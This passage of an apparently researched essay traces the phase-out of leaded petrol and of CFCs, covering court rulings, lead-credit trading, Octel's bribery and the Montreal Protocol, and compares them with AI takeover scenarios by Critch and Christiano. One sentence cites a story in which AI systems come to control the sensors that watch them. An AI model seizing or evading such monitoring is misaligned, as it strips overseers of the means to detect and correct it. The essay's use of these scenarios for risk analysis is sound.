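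Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Oil-industry members of the institute's board pressed Patterson's dean to dismiss him, and he lost research funding. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed his results. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse in school. Critics with ties to the industry accused him of manipulating data, and two official inquiries cleared him.

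### Why carmakers stopped defending lead

The Clean Air Act of 1970 did most to remove lead from petrol, though it was mainly about other pollutants. In it, Congress required 90 per cent cuts in the carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from car exhausts. GM decided that the best way to comply was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system with platinum surfaces on which these gases react to form less harmful ones. Lead ruins those surfaces, so a carmaker that relied on converters needed unleaded petrol at filling stations across the country.

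GM, which had discovered the additive, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after at least four years of work on converters. The timing does not prove that GM sold because of that work, but by the 1970s it no longer earned anything from the additive and had a strong reason to want it gone.

From July 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but small retailers to offer unleaded petrol. Catalytic converters became standard in the 1975 model year, and cars that had them were built with narrow filler necks that took only unleaded nozzles. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded fuel until they replaced their cars. The country's dependence on lead therefore fell with each new car, without anyone having to give up driving.

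Some drivers evaded the rules, as people had during Prohibition, though on a smaller scale. Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, so they put leaded fuel into cars with catalytic converters, which ruined the converters. This gave EPA another reason to eliminate leaded fuel sooner.

### Acting before harm is certain

In 1973, EPA also limited lead in petrol on health grounds, ordering refiners to cut the average from 2.2 grams a gallon to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl and other manufacturers sued. According to EDF (2011), an American environmental campaign group, oil companies testified that the cuts would make petrol unaffordable.

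The case depended on a phrase in the Clean Air Act that let EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. A panel of three federal judges struck down the rules in the winter of 1974–75. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required EPA to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. That would have been very hard to show because lead also came from food, water and paint.

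The full appeals court reversed the panel in March 1976. The majority held that "danger" means a risk of harm, so EPA could weigh the evidence and act if it found the risk significant. According to the summary of the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, regulation under such a law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The vote was close. The ruling rested on Congress's wording, so it did not give regulators a general power to act on suspicion.

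A legislature can decide in advance how much proof a regulator needs. This is an answer to one obstacle in Critch's story, where nobody can stop the companies because nobody can prove harm in law. Regulation was still slow, because EPA kept adjusting the deadlines, and the limits on refineries did not take effect until October 1979.

### The refiners change sides

The 1979 limits applied to a refinery's average across all its petrol, leaded and unleaded. Large refineries had to reach 0.5 grams of lead a gallon, or 0.8 for the first year if they increased their unleaded output. The smallest refineries could average up to 2.65.

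In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the rules. Loeb recalls in *Leading the Charge* that all sides expected the White House to weaken them. Lead manufacturers argued that the additive was disappearing anyway, and small refiners complained that they could not meet the deadlines. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rules instead.

*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) gives two reasons for the reversal. The Centers for Disease Control published alarming new evidence on lead and health in 1982. Several large refiners had also bought the equipment to make high-octane petrol with little lead, and they realised that scrapping the rules would help small competitors that had not. They now wanted EPA to keep the rules and end the exemptions for small refineries. The refiners' reasons were commercial, like those of the CFC producers who changed sides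 a few years later.

The new limit of 1.1 grams a gallon applied only to leaded petrol, whereas the old limit of 0.5 was averaged over all the petrol a refinery made. Suppose a refinery makes a million gallons, half of them leaded. The old rule allows it 500,000 grams of lead and the new one 550,000. If the leaded share falls to a quarter, the old rule still allows 500,000 grams, but the new one allows only 275,000. After 1982, every driver who switched to unleaded reduced the total amount of lead that refiners could use.

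| Date | Limit for large refineries |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams a gallon, averaged over all petrol (0.8 for the first year if unleaded output rose enough) |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | No lead additives in fuel for road vehicles |

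### The sums of 1985

EPA cut the limit by more than 90 per cent within a few months because its economists had shown that a deep cut would bring benefits worth many times its cost. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) compared the 0.1 gram limit with keeping the limit at 1.1 grams.

| Estimated effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
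| Less illness and death from high blood pressure, men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Cheaper vehicle maintenance and better fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Less medical care and remedial teaching for children | 600 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 222 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency expected its 1985 rule cutting lead in petrol to prevent about 5,100 deaths among middle-aged men in 1986 and to bring 171,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

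Three-quarters of the benefit comes from blood pressure, where the evidence was newest and EPA was still asking for more information in 1985. But even without blood pressure, the benefits are more than three times the cost. The figure for children is probably too low, because it counts only what their families and schools would have spent on treatment and extra teaching, and not the value of the abilities the children lost.

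The analysis also changed the politics. Schwartz (1994) argued that it had taken cost out of the dispute and left the two sides arguing about timing. The paper contrasted this with lead paint in housing, where the responsible department produced no comparable estimate and had little success in removing the paint. Schwartz had co-written the analysis and so had an interest in this conclusion, and paint is harder to deal with because it is already on the walls of millions of homes. Still, the Office of Management and Budget, which had to approve new rules for a White House that disliked regulation, supported this one. By then only the lead manufacturers and small refiners were still opposed.

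EPA also considered a complete ban on lead starting in 1988. It estimated the extra cost at $149 million and the extra benefit at between $193 million and $635 million, but held off to protect older engines, in which a little lead cushioned the valves. *Air Pollution* (1986), by the congressional audit office GAO, reported that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams a gallon, which the limit of 0.1 would allow.

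### Trading lead

Sudden cuts in lead would have been very expensive for small refineries, which lacked the equipment to raise octane in other ways. So from late 1982, the EPA let a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to one that used more, as long as the two together met the limit.

Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and a large refinery makes 10 million gallons of petrol in a quarter at 0.9 grams per gallon. It is 2 million grams under the limit and can sell the difference as credits. A small refinery that makes 5 million gallons at 1.5 grams is 2 million grams over. In the early years credits usually sold for less than a cent a gram, so the small refinery could comply by buying the large one's credits for under $20,000. In 1985 EPA also let refineries save credits for later, and they banked 10.6 billion grams to ease the drop in the limit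 to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986. EPA ended trading and the use of banked credits after 1987.

Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking lead credits saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Their estimate relies on anecdotal reports of credit prices, because EPA did not collect them. Refineries' use of the market is better evidence. Traded credits covered about 7 per cent of the lead in 1983 and over 50 per cent by mid-1987. Kerr and Maré, cited by Newell and Rogers, estimated that the cost of finding and making deals reduced the possible gains by only about 10 per cent. Kerr and Newell later found that refineries with low costs were the most likely to install new equipment, as economists would expect.

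Some service stations discovered that adding alcohol to leaded petrol lowered its average lead content and earned them credits. By early 1985 about 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and within a year there were about 600. EPA had planned for some 250 refineries. Many of the blenders' reports were full of errors. Some firms cheated by claiming credits for petrol they had never made, and buyers could resell false credits several times before officials noticed. After EPA began auditing suspect firms, it proposed more than $54 million in penalties in 1987 alone.

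The refinery limits accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or just over half a million tons. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones whose catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel. The limits brought the reductions forward by several years, but replacing the cars would eventually have removed most of the lead. In 1995 leaded fuel made up 0.6 per cent of American petrol sales, and the ban of January 1996 ended the remaining sales. The average level of lead in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

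Motorists paid most of the cost, which EPA estimated at less than 2 cents a gallon in real terms. Many very small refineries closed, though the end of government price controls that had favoured them also contributed. Unlike Parliament, which had compensated slaveholders, the government did not compensate the lead manufacturers.

The country also had to replace the octane that lead had provided. Changes to the refining process supplied roughly two-thirds of it, and other additives, including MTBE, supplied the rest. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*).

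### The rest of the world

Rich countries had mostly stopped using leaded petrol by 2000. It was still common elsewhere, and in 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched a partnership to help the remaining countries switch. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) counts 117 countries that were still using it less than twenty years earlier. Substitutes were already on sale, and the World Bank had estimated in 1996 that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching.

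The companies that still made the additive had a strong incentive to delay the phase-out. Octel, a British firm later renamed Innospec, paid officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, charged that the bribes had sustained sales to state-owned refineries and oil companies. According to Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of foreign-bribery cases, the company paid about $6.3 million and promised another $2.9 million in return for contracts that brought in $176.7 million in revenue and $60.1 million in profit. In Indonesia the bribes began by 2000 and continued until the country stopped needing the additive in 2005.

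Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010, and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London the same day. UPI (2010) lists a criminal fine of $14.1 million, civil settlements of $13.4 million and a British fine of $12.7 million. These total $40.2 million, about two-thirds of the profit on the contracts. Paul Jennings, a former chief executive, later pleaded guilty in Britain to conspiring to bribe officials in both countries, according to Law360's *Ex-Innospec CEO Cops To UK Foreign Bribery Charges*.

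Iraq was among the last countries to give up leaded petrol, and Algeria followed in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) announced that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. The savings figure comes from a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge. According to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, the study counted the economic benefits of better health, lower medical bills and less crime, which earlier research had linked to lead exposure.

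Nobody can check estimates like this against records, because they compare the real world with one in which every country kept using leaded petrol. The crime component is the least certain, since researchers still dispute how much of the fall in crime came from lower lead exposure. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because blood lead fell in country after country as the fuel disappeared.

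### Leaded fuel for aircraft

Jets use unleaded kerosene, but small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, usually 100LL (LL stands for "low lead"). Hackaday's *Why Leaded Fuel Is Still A Thing* (2026) gives the dose as 0.56 grams a litre, which is higher than in many leaded car fuels of the last century. Aircraft engines run under heavy load for long periods and need high-octane fuel, and adding lead is the easiest way to raise the octane.

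In 2023 the EPA found that lead from aircraft endangers public health. Aviation fuel is now the largest source of lead in American air, according to a guide for airports described in AVweb's *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan* (2026). Even so, a 2024 law requires airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless a replacement that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised for nearly all piston aircraft becomes available sooner. Congress wanted to ensure that pilots could still get fuel their engines could safely burn.

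The FAA published its plan for the move to unleaded aviation fuel in July 2026. The plan keeps the goal of an unleaded fleet by 2030, and the agency is testing three fuels (FAA, 2026). The detailed schedules for the national change and for Alaska are still unsettled (Ryan, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, 2026). A few days earlier, the FAA's deputy administrator had called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*, 2026).

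An unleaded substitute for leaded aviation fuel already exists. Papaefstathiou (2026) writes in *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, a post on his flying blog, that the FAA approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel for the whole piston-aircraft fleet in 2022, and that four airports sell it. He blames institutions that looked no further than their next financial quarter, lawsuit or election. He is a frustrated customer, though, and Ryan's reports suggest that officials still have real technical questions to answer.

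Unlike GM, aircraft manufacturers had no catalytic converters that required unleaded fuel, so they lacked GM's reason to push for it. Offering an unleaded alternative has not been enough to end leaded fuel sales. Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also offering unleaded fuel.

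## CFCs and the ozone treaty, 1974 to today

Thomas Midgley, whose researchers found the lead additive for petrol, also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. Refrigerators then used gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs, which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, did neither. DuPont sold them as Freon, and by the 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean electronic parts. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

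Industrial countries stopped almost all production of CFCs in the mid-1990s, and developing countries had to follow by 2010. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required this, with ending 99 per cent of the world's production of chemicals that destroy ozone. Marco Gonzalez, who co-wrote the paper, ran the treaty's secretariat, but measurements of the air also show the chemicals declining.

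### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use but also kept them in the air for decades. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them with an instrument he had invented and calculated that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually become of them. In 1974 they proposed in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Up there the light is strong enough to break CFCs apart and free their chlorine, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

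- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom then removes the captured atom from the chlorine, which can react with ozone again. Because the cycle doesn't use up chlorine, one chlorine atom can destroy a very large number of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. But nobody had yet measured any loss, and because CFCs last so long, most of the damage from each year's production would come decades later.

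### Spray cans first

CFC makers responded much as the lead manufacturers had. They paid for research into the theory and for full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned it. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. DuPont asked officials to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

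Consumer companies acted before the federal government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large firms followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays. By 1978, when federal agencies banned all non-essential CFC aerosols, almost every American company had already switched to replacements. These were cheaper, so consumers lost very little from the ban.

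Congress had meanwhile dealt with the problem of proof in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, whose wording on ozone made regulation the default even while the science was uncertain. *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, credits much of that wording to Radford Byerly, a staff member of the House Science Committee. In 1976, a court had upheld the limits on lead because of the Act's existing wording.

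Canada and Sweden also banned CFC aerosols, but most of Europe did not, and European firms such as Britain's ICI kept selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market by acting early. The lost sales left them with too many plants, and for more than a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation.

### Substitutes on the shelf

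DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1976 the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon, and in 1980 it patented a way to make it. HFC-134a is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), a refrigerant that contains no chlorine and so does almost no harm to ozone.

DuPont then stopped paying for the research. In 1980 the EPA had proposed extending the aerosol rules to other uses and eventually banning CFCs, and DuPont had helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan. The threat soon passed, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its prediction of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent in reports of 1982 and 1983, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. DuPont's scientists had found several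 possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while customers could still buy cheap CFCs.

### The ozone hole and the treaty of 1987

In March 1985 a group of countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Japanese scientists had published similar readings a year earlier without recognising what they meant.

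Nobody had predicted an ozone loss so large or so sudden. The models did not include the effect of clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns in spring. Researchers established this only later, and in 1986 they were still arguing over whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible.

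That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put expected CFC sales into the available models. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. In almost every case they tested, continued growth led to significant ozone loss. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the head of the Alliance concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

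In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international limit on CFC production. With a fixed supply, customers in growing markets could not count on CFCs, so they would have a reason to pay for substitutes, which DuPont expected to cost five to ten times as much. The industry also conceded that it could develop these substitutes within about five years.

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial members agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Environmental groups and the EPA had wanted to end CFC use completely within ten years, while DuPont had wanted to take twenty or thirty. DuPont backed the compromise partly because the alternative was a stricter American law that would not bind its European rivals.

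### DuPont's second reversal and the faster cuts

The evidence became much stronger within months. Research aircraft found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, inside the ozone hole. On 15 March 1988 a panel of scientists, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Hoechst, the largest German producer, endorsed a phase-out that December and in April 1989 set itself a deadline of 1995.

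Governments then tightened the treaty faster than almost anyone had expected. The deadlines below applied to industrial countries. Halons are fire-extinguishing chemicals that contain bromine. Methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride are solvents. HCFCs are chemically similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone.

| Meeting | Main CFCs | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze, then a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century | Freeze on halons |
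| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut by 1995, end by 2000 | Limits on methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride; voluntary end to HCFCs by 2040 at the latest |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | Halons end by 1994, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride by 1996; binding limits on HCFCs; methyl bromide added |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | HCFCs end by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |

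Rich countries phased out CFCs, a billion-dollar product, 22 years after the first warning and less than eleven years after the ozone hole was discovered. This was quick compared with leaded petrol. It falls within the 3 to 30 years that Christiano guessed people might have in his story, but in Critch's version 1d they have less than two years.

Manufacturers that used CFCs adapted at very different speeds. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not replace CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards, and the American military required it in its contracts. But in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a natural product could clean the boards, and other firms redesigned their processes so that boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The electronics firms' claim was unreliable, as was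 the oil industry's claim to the Surgeon General in 1925 that there was no alternative to lead in gasoline.

Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement for CFCs. By 1993 American carmakers were worried about servicing the air conditioning in 140 million cars already on the road, and the government asked DuPont, which had once fought the ban, to keep making CFCs for a year longer than it had planned.

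### How the treaty kept countries in

The treaty's first advantage was that few companies made CFCs. In 1988 Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, counted 38 in the world and said that you could put them all in one room, according to a reader who quotes him in a comment beneath Pielke's essay. Almost all the countries that produced CFCs or used large amounts signed in 1987, so they faced few rivals outside the treaty.

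The treaty also barred members from buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later from selling to them. A country that refused to sign in order to attract CFC factories would have lost its best customers, so it had little to gain from lax rules like those that draw companies in Critch's version 1c. Many factories that used CFCs in developing countries also belonged to multinationals based in member states, or exported to those states.

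Poorer countries still had a strong objection. Industrial countries had used more than 80 per cent of the CFCs and now wanted everyone else to give them up just as refrigerators were becoming affordable. Demand in developing countries was growing fast enough to undo the cuts elsewhere. The treaty gave these countries extra time, and in 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs. The fund covers developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. Developing countries also asked rich countries to make companies license their technology, but the rich countries refused.

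Finally, members could start with modest cuts and deepen them. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists reviewed the evidence regularly, and some of the engineers came from companies that were already trying to phase out CFCs. If members agreed to speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covered, the new schedule bound everyone without another ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment. Andersen and colleagues count six rounds of faster schedules and five amendments by 2016. In 2009 the protocol became the first treaty that every member of the United Nations had ratified.

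### Why the industry gave way

Maxwell and Briscoe explain the reversal mainly through profit. By the mid-1980s CFCs were a cheap bulk product with weak prices, partly because of the American aerosol ban. The substitutes were hard to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so the few large companies that could make them would face little competition and could charge more. No customer would choose the more expensive product while CFCs were legal, so only governments could create the market. Customers had little reason to fight, since the chemical made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe call the result a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Carmakers had changed sides on lead in a similar way, but DuPont was giving up a product it still sold.

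Substitutes cannot by themselves explain when DuPont changed its position on regulation. The company held its patent on making HFC-134a from 1980 and spent the next six years opposing regulation. The new developments of 1985 and 1986 were the ozone hole and the renewed threat of American rules. A cruder version of the argument about substitutes is that DuPont wanted CFCs banned because its patents were running out. Its managers denied that patents had influenced them, but this is weak evidence because they would probably have denied it anyway.

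Falkner doubts that the industry was as powerful, or gained as much, as the profit explanation suggests. CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about half a per cent of Hoechst's, so neither company was defending its core business. After fighting regulation for over ten years, the producers lost a profitable niche and paid heavily to replace it. They also lost customers. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, simple fuels such as butane that chemical companies could not sell at a premium, and electronics firms eliminated the solvent altogether. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 per cent of the former uses of CFCs had moved to HFCs and similar fluorinated chemicals.

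These facts are consistent if DuPont expected large profits and then earned less than it had hoped. Falkner's more useful evidence comes from comparing the industries that bought CFCs. They all faced the same treaty deadlines, but electronics firms switched away from CFCs in a few years and refrigerator makers took much longer, so the treaty alone cannot explain the difference. Falkner attributes it to how each industry used CFCs and how much it depended on the chemical companies. He thinks rapid progress in some industries then persuaded governments that they could tighten the schedule.

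DuPont said it had followed the science. This explains its 1988 decision to phase out CFCs better than its 1986 support for a limit. In 1986 researchers still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, and governments signed the treaty before the decisive measurements appeared. Falkner argues that even in 1988 the panel's report did not oblige anyone to choose a complete phase-out, and that DuPont could have defended the existing treaty as a reasonable compromise. Maxwell and Briscoe add that a DuPont vice-president urged colleagues to announce first because other producers would otherwise take the credit.

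Pielke argues that the government began with the CFC uses that were easy to replace, the threat of regulation encouraged companies to look for substitutes, and each advance made the next rule easier to pass. He disputes a simpler story in which scientists became certain, the public became alarmed, governments acted and industry then invented substitutes. He cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, just after the treaty, in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Leading newspapers in several countries had also published very little about ozone between 1977 and 1985.

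The poll shows that a government can halt an industry without a public outcry. The poll is weaker evidence that alarm did not matter, because the newspaper figures stop just as the ozone hole was discovered. Shoppers in 1975 had also already made CFC sprays a liability for the companies that sold them, and officials and executives may have been more frightened than the public was. Maxwell and Briscoe think that the image of a hole in the sky broke the deadlock, and that a gradual decline in ozone would not have.

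### A country that would have gained by acting alone

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers another reason why the United States pressed for the treaty. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, using official estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits to the United States. The ozone figures come from the EPA and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

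| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States makes the same cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit comes from skin cancers that Americans would avoid over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how the EPA valued future lives and on its forecasts of CFC use. Even if the benefit of acting alone were only a tenth of the estimate, it would still be more than six times the cost. The United States used so many CFCs that its own cuts protected a good part of the ozone above it. By contrast, Sunstein expected Americans to pay far more under the Kyoto Protocol than they would gain.

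Unlike Britain, which accepted a loss for a moral cause when it halted its slave trade in 1807, the United States would have gained overall from halting CFCs even if every other country had refused to join. The claim that no country stops alone what its rivals continue therefore fails when stopping spares that country enough harm. In Christiano's stories, a country that stops gets little protection because its rivals' AI systems keep running, and it also falls behind militarily.

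### Methyl bromide and the exemptions

The treaty worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests and weeds before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Its bromine destroys ozone more effectively than chlorine does. Members added it to the treaty in 1992, and in 1997 industrial countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except where users had no workable and affordable alternative.

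American growers said they had no substitute for the ozone-depleting pesticide methyl bromide. For 2005, when its use was meant to end, the United States won exemptions equal to more than a third of what it had used in 1991. The exemptions shrank year by year, but California's strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. The treaty's members never set a deadline for ending the pesticide's use on exported goods, and that use continues.

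Growers had alternatives, but these often worked less reliably or cost more, and the extra cost reduced growers' income. The companies that made CFCs expected to sell the replacements, but strawberry growers had no such prospect. The growers also had well-organised support in Congress.

### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 all members had to stop making CFC-11, except for small exempted uses. Manufacturers had used it mainly to blow foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but the leak should shrink each year. Annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, so someone had almost certainly started making it again. The northern hemisphere had more of the gas than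 the southern, and the difference was growing, which suggested a source in the north. Readings in Hawaii indicated that the source was in eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a second team of scientists located the source region using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. When the readings rose, they used computer models of the winds to trace where the air had come from. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

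China's government inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the owners. By 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply, and two studies published in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase. The violation had lasted about six years, and scientists took most of that time to notice it. They could detect it because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so manufacturers who hid a workshop from inspectors could not keep the gas from reaching instruments in other countries. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a future in which AI systems eventually control the sensors too.

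### Substitutes that warm the planet

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed global warming. But many of the HFCs that replaced them trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Similarly, MTBE replaced some of the lead in petrol but caused a new problem.

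Falkner describes concerns that HFCs would contribute to warming as early as the first race to develop them. In 1988, scientists warned that HCFC-22, another favoured substitute, might soon be unacceptable. Companies and officials wanted replacements that would work in existing equipment and largely ignored the warnings.

Household refrigerators could also use hydrocarbons. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten that did. Germany's large manufacturers opposed hydrocarbon refrigerators until the market shifted, and by 1996 these made up 90 per cent of German household sales. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFCs. Hydrocarbons are flammable, so the safety concern had a basis, but millions of German households were soon using the refrigerators.

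Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009. Members agreed to do so at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019. It requires cuts of 80 per cent or more by the late 2040s, with later deadlines for developing countries. India, for example, must freeze HFCs in 2028 and cut them by 85 per cent by 2047. The amendment is expected to avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

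World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all members met their first targets. The totals come from governments' own reports, which look wrong for at least one gas, HFC-23. This gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and factories are supposed to destroy it. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes atmospheric measurements that suggest higher emissions of HFC-23 than countries declare.

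Funding is also shrinking. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024–26, and the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that it would need $1.23–1.69 billion for the next three years. But members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). At the same meeting, campaigners reported illegal and mislabelled refrigerants across Africa and warned that fluorinated refrigerants add to pollution by PFAS, long-lasting "forever chemicals" (KBC, *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*).

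### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the United Nations weather agency. WMO also reports the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

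The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of this trend because weather changes it so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air inside cold for longer. A NASA scientist estimates in NOAA (2026) that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The agencies still expect the layer to recover later this century.

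The largest threat to that timetable may be the continued production of ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, meaning ingredients that chemical companies convert into other products such as plastics. The treaty does not limit this use because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstocks would escape and that production would decline, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain. The team now projects that 3.6 per cent will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes. That could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

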